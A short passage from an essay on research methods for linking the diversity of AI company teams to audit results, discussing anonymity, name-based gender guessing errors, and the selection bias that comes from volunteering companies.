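Researchers who follow teams over time need identifying information that many people would rather not give. In a team of eight with one black woman, a breakdown by race and gender identifies her, and yearly updates show when she leaves. Magalhães and colleagues protected their students by collecting no names and shuffling the forms, but they then could not follow up individual answers. Breda and colleagues put a code on each anonymous questionnaire to link it to school records. An independent body could hold AI companies' coded staff records, link them to the audit scores and publish only the overall estimates.

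If companies refuse to share their records, researchers could use public ones. The Conversation's *AI is in danger of becoming too male* describes a comparison of AI papers with and without women among their authors. Contributor lists in some companies' technical reports could provide a similar count for individual models. But these lists rarely show who made the important decisions and may leave out contractors who label data.

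Guessing gender from names also makes changes look smaller than they are. If the method misclassified a tenth of women and a tenth of men, a team with 20% women would appear to have 26%, and a real rise of 10 points would look like 8. Guessing race from names is often less reliable, and some countries restrict the collection of data on race. Breda and colleagues list their students' nationality and social class but not their race, so even this careful trial can't show whether the visits worked equally well for black and white girls.

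Companies that volunteer their records may also be unusual, because those with diverse teams and well-tested systems have the least to fear from a study. If only those companies joined the panel, they would be too similar for researchers to learn much from comparing them.
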